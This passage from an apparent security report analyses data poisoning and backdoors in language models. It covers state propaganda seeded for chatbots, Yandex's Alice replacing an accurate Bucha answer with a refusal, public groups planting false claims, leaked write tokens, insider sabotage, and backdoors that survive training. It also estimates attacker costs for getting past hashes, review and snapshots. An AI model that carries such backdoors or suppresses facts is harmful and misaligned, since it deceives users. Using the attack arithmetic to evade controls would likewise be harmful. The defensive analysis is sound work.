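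Developers can also slant a model's answers. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes an audit of six models on seven Russian narratives in three languages. Alice, a chatbot by the Russian company Yandex, repeated Kremlin narratives in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven English questions. The auditor also recorded Alice producing an accurate reply about the killings in Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The model had evidently learned the facts, and something Yandex added later suppressed them.

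Some developers have started to remove the Pravda network's pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the network's, and knew of no earlier language model with such a filter. Removing the domains doesn't remove every copy of the network's claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that people often cite Pravda sites as sources on Wikipedia, which most developers trust more than a random website.

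### Web pages written for chatbots to find

Companies already sell generative engine optimisation, a service for getting pages into chatbots' answers. It is named after search engine optimisation, the older trade of moving pages up in search results. In his study, Miller counts more than 50 such companies and says the method works on the live web "without touching the model at all". He doesn't accuse them of working for governments.

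Governments have shown an interest, though. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes how the Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology built to get them cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. The choice of technology makes the aim fairly clear, unlike in the Pravda case. It is less clear whether the effort worked, since critics say only that the reports may shape chatbots' answers. If they do, it is through retrieval, at least until a developer trains a model on them.

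Much smaller groups have also manipulated AI output. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As public contributors, they needed only forum accounts. The example is consistent with what the retrieval experiments suggest, since the planted posts had little competition when nobody else had written about Trump dying of rabies.

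The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, targets model training and relies on sympathetic website owners to pass its faulty text and code to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 14 documents from the project in Common Crawl, an archive that developers train on. There is no public evidence that the project has changed a model, and 14 documents would be very few even for the simplest backdoor.

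### Files that somebody could have changed

Leaked access tokens give outsiders the access of an employee. A token works like a password for a program, and developers sometimes leave one in code that they publish. In 2023, the company Lasso Security searched public code for tokens to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. It found more than 1,600 tokens that still worked, and 655 of them allowed changes as well as reading. Some belonged to organisations whose models have millions of users.

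Anyone with one of those tokens could have edited a dataset without publishing anything on the web, waiting for a crawler to collect it or getting it past a filter. The change would also have appeared under the token owner's name, so a record of who made each edit would have been wrong.

The cloud security company Wiz reported a similar mistake by Microsoft in the same year. Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link so that people could download image-recognition models from the company's cloud storage. The link gave access to the whole storage account, about 38 terabytes, and allowed visitors to overwrite and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the models or any dataset in the account.

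Suppliers make the same kind of error. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplies training data to leading developers, kept project documents for clients such as Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Many of the documents contained instructions for the contractors who write and rate answers. An attacker who changed an instruction could have influenced hundreds of honest raters, more efficiently than by becoming a rater. The experiments on poisoned ratings don't cover this possibility, because in them the attacker has to supply each bad rating personally.

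None of these reports showed that anybody had used the access to alter data, but none could rule it out. To rule out tampering, the owner would need a trusted earlier copy for comparison or a complete log of changes. The openings we know about were found by security researchers and journalists, who had a reason to publish, while an attacker who found one first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

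In the clearest public case of insider sabotage, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports had exaggerated the damage, and it later sued the intern. He was accused of disrupting training jobs, not of planting a behaviour in a model, but the case shows that junior staff can have enough access to interfere with training for some time.

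Sabotage of that kind gets noticed because the training goes wrong. If an employee added 50 well-written examples to a fine-tuning set, the training run would look normal, and the poisoned models in the experiments scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The insider cases that become public are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones.

### What practitioners report and what datasets record

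Surveys can cover organisations that have had no public incident, but they record what people believe about their systems, not what an attacker could do. For *Adversarial Machine Learning — Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. They named poisoning most often as the attack on machine learning that would hurt them most. Staff at 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

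Those interviews took place before chatbots became common, and respondents' fear of an attack does not show how often it happens. Some had in mind Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon began posting abuse. Tay is arguably the best-known real case of poisoning by the public, but it learned directly from its conversations, and developers now train large language models differently.

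Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about access and compared their answers with the assumptions in research on six kinds of attack, including poisoning. Every kind of access assumed in the research existed somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had more information than outsiders usually have.

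This supports the complaint by He and colleagues that poisoning papers seldom justify the access they assume. It is weaker evidence that any particular organisation is safe. A survey respondent who says that outsiders can't reach the training data is describing who is meant to have access, and the researchers at Microsoft presumably thought that their link allowed only downloads. A respondent may also not count a data supplier, or the volunteers behind a public dataset, as outsiders with access.

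Audits of the datasets themselves avoid that problem, because the auditor can check the records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences listed were wrong. Many of the datasets combined or repackaged earlier ones, and information about the originals was lost.

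A missing licence is a legal problem and doesn't make a dataset poisoned, but it suggests that an investigator would have little information about where the data came from. If a collection doesn't record which earlier datasets it was built from, its users can't tell whether it includes a poisoned one, even after someone has published a warning.

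## What access controls and provenance stop, and what they do not

Several of the exposed datasets in the previous section were open to strangers because somebody had granted too much access or leaked a token. Ordinary security tools can prevent such mistakes or limit the damage. They protect the data an organisation holds, but they do much less about text it collects from the web, because people can publish there without its permission.

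### Limiting who can write

The most basic control is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its owner's job requires. Someone who writes training examples needs to add them but seldom needs to change other people's. An engineer who trains models needs to read the training set but may not need to edit it. The same limits apply to anyone who steals the account, so a thief with a read-only token can read the dataset but can't use the token to poison it.

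Least privilege doesn't restrain people whose jobs require write access. For them, an organisation can require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. An insider then needs either an accomplice or poison that looks like ordinary data, and the poison is probably easier to arrange. Wan and colleagues planted a bias with correctly labelled examples, and Hu and colleagues generated some poisoned documents that read like routine technical notes, such as a programmer's description of a small infrastructure fix. A reviewer who reads examples one at a time may also miss a pattern that shows up only across fifty of them.

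A third control is a holding area that training software can't read, where new data stays until someone has checked it. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends verifying a dataset before taking it in, storing nothing suspicious, and signing the dataset on arrival, in that order. Automatic checks catch only some of the poisoned data. NIST notes that they work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. Fifty poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 would be a small share, at 0.05%.

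Holding new data before training on it is useful in itself, because it gives people time to notice something odd. NIST describes two attacks on systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter. In the other, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make the scanning service VirusTotal misclassify it. The attackers needed no special permissions. A delay would have given the operators a chance to spot a flood of similar submissions before their systems learned from it.

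### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic hashes stop split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys a lapsed domain and replaces images that a dataset already lists. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each item, and users recalculate the hashes after downloading and discard any item that doesn't match.

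Hashes give little protection against an employee who can edit both the data and the list of hashes. A digital signature does protect against this. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. Under the NSA guidance, organisations should check the database's certificate at every training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. To get past this check, an insider needs the signing key as well as write access, so the organisation should give them to different people.

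After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten image datasets in their original study, six of the ten added the recommended hashes. Two small collections of faces already had them. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes such as resizing, and an attacker can evade them with a specially altered image. The last dataset, VGG Face, has no hashes.

Hashes only help if users check them. For each of the two face collections, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked hashes. The larger datasets are in a better position because about three quarters of their download requests come from one tool, and the researchers added a hash check to it. A hash must also cover the image itself. One release of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, so checking them can't detect a replaced image.

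Strict checking can discard many harmless files, because files also change for reasons other than an attack. The Conceptual Captions dataset listed 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those available. The researchers found no sign of an attack on this dataset, so nearly all of the discarded images were probably harmless copies that a website had resized or compressed.

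A more basic limit is that a hash calculated after poisoning can't reveal it, because the hash shows only whether a file has changed since then. According to Carlini and colleagues, the original image files of LAION-400M no longer exist, so its hashes presumably describe a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the replacement would now match the hash and pass as genuine. Similarly, if a company signs a fine-tuning set that already contains an annotator's poisoned examples, the signature covers those examples too, and later users may trust them more because of it.

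### Change logs and provenance

The NSA recommends an append-only database log, which stores every lasting change to the data, even the cropping of an image, as a new entry with a note of what changed. The log doesn't keep a poisoned example out, but an investigator can use it afterwards to see when the example arrived, which account added it and what else came from that account.

The investigator has to find a poisoned example before using the log. Poison forensics, one of the techniques in NIST's review, traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. An investigator could then look up the source of those examples in the log. However, most of the backdoor defences NIST reviews were built for image classifiers, and tracing one behaviour through trillions of tokens of text would be much harder.

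A private log can't show customers whether they all received the same data. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could send a poisoned copy to one company and clean copies to everyone else. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose a public log of what each dataset contains, modelled on the public record of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone could compare their copy with the public entry.

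Even a complete log records only who supplied a text, not whether the text is true. The NSA guidance makes the same point about content credentials, which are signed labels that record a file's origin and edits. A developer who finds a state broadcaster's article in a corpus can use its provenance to decide whether to keep it, but someone still has to judge how reliable the broadcaster is.

### Snapshots that are harder to time

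Carlini and colleagues suggest two defences against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot copies it. Both make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer.

The first is to copy the articles in random order over a full day. Reviewers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia. If the attacker can't predict when the snapshot will reach an article, the chance that it does so while the edit is still there is roughly:

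2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%

The second is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. If the time for corrections were extended from five minutes to a day, moderators would reverse 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. If other users' changes were also applied, an attacker could tamper with the snapshot during the waiting period.

Each method would still let through about a tenth of bad edits. The researchers estimated a 6.5% success rate for a well-timed attack on the old system, but that was a deliberately cautious minimum, so the figures aren't comparable and it is unclear how much a random order would help. An attacker could also repeat the edit from several accounts, or choose quiet articles and languages with few moderators. Waiting doesn't help if the false edit looks correct to reviewers.

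### Comments and other text from users

A planted comment reaches a training corpus only if three parties let it through. According to Graf and colleagues, the site owner controls who can post, the crawler's operator controls what it captures, and the developer controls the filters. The developer can't make other people moderate their websites, but can decide what to do with the comments it receives.

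A developer could treat comments separately from the articles above them. Graf and colleagues found comment sections by looking for the code of known commenting platforms. A developer could do the same before reducing each page to plain text, while the boundary between article and comments is still visible, and then drop the comments or filter them more strictly than the articles.

If this method removed 90% of comments, an attacker who wanted 250 in the corpus would have to post about 63,000 instead of 6,300. The developer would lose genuine comments too, and Graf and colleagues did not test how that would affect a model. The method is also no use for forums, where users' posts make up the whole page.

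Developers who train on users' ratings face the same problem. The NSA guidance says that user feedback needs the same security standards as other training data. A simple measure is to limit how many ratings count from each account. The simulated attack by Hillel and colleagues used 200 ratings, so with a limit of ten, the attacker would need 20 accounts. Those would be hard to get if each account had to belong to a verified customer, but easy if accounts were free and anonymous.

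### Editing rights on a retrieval store

Editing rights keep outsiders from writing to a closed retrieval store, but "access control" often refers to who may read the documents. In their survey of retrieval security, Xu and colleagues group access control with confidentiality, and their example is a system that checks whether a user may see a document before using it in an answer. A company could have such a system and still let every employee edit the returns policy.

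A safer arrangement lets each editor change only the documents they are responsible for, and requires a second person's approval where an error would be harmful, as in a hospital's dosage guidelines. The approver should read the text that the software extracts from the file as well as the page on the screen. Xu and colleagues list an attack called PhantomText that hides material when the system loads a document, and a reviewer who sees only the normal page could miss it.

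Editing rights have an advantage over filters because an account without those rights can't plant a document, whatever the document is meant to do. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 describe attacks meant to have a broad effect, such as changing the answer to any question about a particular company. Only two of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

### Which control works against which attacker

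In the table, "stops" means the control blocks the attack if it works as intended. "Slows" means the attacker needs more time, accounts or luck, or is more likely to be caught. "Open" means the control makes little difference. The entries follow from how each control works, because no tests compare all the controls.

| Control | Public contributor | Source owner | Supplier | Insider with write access | Controller of the training process |
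|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege write access | Open, if a crawler collects the text | Open, if a crawler collects the text | Slows: can change only its own deliveries | Slows: can change only what the job requires | Open |
| Second reviewer | Open | Open | Slows | Slows: needs an accomplice or convincing poison | Slows, if changes to training code also need approval |
| Holding area | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows, if staff changes pass through it | Open |
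| Hashes and signatures | Open | Stops changes after hashing; open before | Stops changes after delivery; open before | Stops changes to signed data, if someone else holds the key | Open: can skip the check |
| Append-only log | Open | Open | Slows: traceable | Slows: traceable | Slows, if someone else keeps the log |
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Slows | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Separate handling of comments | Slows | Open | Open | Open | Open |
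| Editing rights on a retrieval store | Stops, if the store is closed; open if it indexes the web | Stops, if the store is closed; open if it indexes the web | Slows | Slows: can change only some documents | Stops, unless they also have editing rights |

These controls do not stop a training engineer who can switch off the signature check, approve their own code and edit the log. They work against that engineer only if someone else runs them.

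### Two organisations with the same data

The controls can matter a lot even when the data is identical. In an invented example, two organisations each fine-tune a model on the same 10,000 examples, written by 200 annotators. An attacker needs to get 250 poisoned examples into either set.

In the first organisation, any annotator can overwrite any part of the shared dataset, and there is no record of who changed what. An attacker with one annotator's account could poison the dataset in perhaps an afternoon.

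In the second, each account may add at most 50 examples and can't change anyone else's. The attacker now needs five accounts:

250 ÷ 50 = 5

To get around the limit, an attacker would have to recruit four colleagues, steal their passwords, or get hired under five names. The limit works only if the organisation checks that each account belongs to a different person.

The second organisation also has a reviewer read a random 2% of the examples, or 200 in all. Suppose the reviewer recognises a poisoned example half the time. The chance of catching any particular one is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so each has a 99% chance of escaping. The chance that all 250 escape is:

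0.99^250 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

The reviewer therefore finds at least one poisoned example about 92% of the time, despite reading only one example in fifty and missing half the poisoned ones they read.

Provenance determines what the organisation can do next. It can use the log to find which account added the example and withdraw all 50 from that account. The 200 that remain are fewer than the attacker needs. The reviewer can also look for a pattern in the 50 and search the rest of the set for it. The first organisation would be just as likely to find something with the same spot check, but it could remove only the examples it had found. To remove the rest, it would have to read all 10,000, which would take one person about four weeks at a minute each, or go back to an older copy if it had one.

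These figures are illustrative, and two of the assumptions favour the defender. One is the number of examples the attacker needs, which was roughly 30 to 100 for simple backdoors in the fine-tuning experiments. If 50 are enough, a single account can supply them all, and the spot check misses them 61% of the time. The limit for each account therefore has to be well below the number an attack needs, and the reviewer has to read more than 2%.

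The other assumption is that the reviewer has an independent chance of recognising each poisoned example. But one attacker's examples may all look alike. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer can recognise this kind of poison, the whole set goes undetected about half the time, however many examples the reviewer reads.

The organisation can improve its chance of catching the poison, without reading more examples, by checking one from each account instead of 200 at random. If five accounts have added only poisoned examples and the reviewer recognises one half the time, the chance of missing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

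### Why the spot check fails on a web crawl

The same check would not work on a web crawl, partly because of its size. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2% is 20 million, which would take one person about 160 years to read at a minute each. If 250 documents in the corpus are poisoned, a reviewer who reads only 200 has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding one.

The limit on each account has no good equivalent either. A developer could limit how many documents come from each website, but an attacker could get around this by posting one comment on each of 6,300 sites. If the developer found one of those comments and removed everything from that site, the corpus would lose an honest website while the attacker's other comments remained. The provenance record identifies only the site because the crawler can't determine who wrote the comment.

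A crawl also has no trusted original to check hashes against and no curator to spot malicious edits, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Web pages change so much for ordinary reasons that a large change isn't suspicious. The researchers mention trusting material only if it appears on many websites as a possible substitute. The NSA guidance adopts this idea for web-crawled data in general.

Requiring several websites to agree before accepting a claim has problems for text. Attackers already use commenting software to post the same claim on thousands of sites, and the Pravda network has about 150 domains. Agreement between websites is evidence only if their owners are independent, which is hard to tell from the pages themselves. The rule would also exclude true information that only one site has published.

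### How official guidance compares with the evidence

The joint guidance on AI data security from May 2025 is the most detailed official advice on these controls. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists the guidance's main readers as defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies, and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of them use or adapt AI systems and don't pretrain their own models. The advice suits them well, because signatures, logs and access limits work best on data that an organisation holds itself. The guidance advises organisations that can't properly vet web-crawled datasets not to use them for now.

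The advice to add more clean training data, so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it, fits less well with the experiments. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data barely weakened a backdoor, and Clarke and colleagues even saw it strengthen one. The advice appears in a passage on false information, where it makes more sense because accurate documents can contradict a false claim.

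The guidance on monitoring also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are probably natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attack. An operator watching for a sudden drop would miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary test scores unchanged, as the one in Hu and colleagues' agents did.

NIST's AI 100-2 (2025) classifies attacks and defences but sets no rules. It calls hash checking of web downloads a basic integrity check and warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult, which agrees with the evidence on filters. It is less consistent about how hard poisoning is to carry out. Its chapter on predictive AI (systems such as spam filters) says poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires control over the training process, but its examples, which include the Gmail and VirusTotal cases, involve outsiders who only sent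 in data. Its chapter on generative AI describes web-scale training data as a large target and says attacks on it may be practical.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, which includes documenting where it came from. Article 15(5) requires suitable protection against attacks, including data poisoning. Developers choose how to meet these requirements. A company could document the origin of every file and still train on poisoned data, because provenance can't establish that a text is true.

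Neither article applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Many chatbots fall into neither group, so the two articles won't cover them even after those dates.

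### The objection from the open web

The strongest objection to relying on these controls is that pretraining needs text from the open web, and internal controls cannot restrict who writes it. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent through pretraining text. The backdoor survived every later stage of clean training, so even perfect security for the developer's internal files would not have stopped it.

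Companies that build on somebody else's model are also exposed to any poisoning of that model. The NSA guidance suggests asking the provider to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. An honest provider could sign that statement for a backdoored model if it did not know about the poisoning.

The developer still chooses which text to use, even though the objection is correct about who writes it. Choosing sources carefully helps most against attacks that need a lot of poison. The agent backdoor worked well with about 500,000 documents and hardly at all with 2,500. If a developer took no more than 1,000 documents from any one website, an attacker using their own sites would need 500 of them to supply 500,000 documents. New domains are cheap, so this is a weaker barrier than a limit on verified annotators, but hundreds of new sites about the same subject might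 attract attention. The developer would also lose a good deal of text from large, reputable websites. The limit would do nothing against the gibberish backdoor, because one site could supply all 250 documents.

Developers and their customers can also limit what a deployed model can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that a bad output does less harm. If an agent works on an isolated machine that can connect only to approved addresses, it can't download the attacker's script, even though the backdoor is still in the model. Requiring a person to approve any command that runs downloaded code gives similar protection, as long as the person reads the command first. These measures work whether the poison came from a commenter, a supplier or an employee, and the operator doesn't have to know the trigger.

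Restricting a model's actions doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with a false statement about a vaccine. Someone has to check such answers against a source the attacker couldn't have edited.
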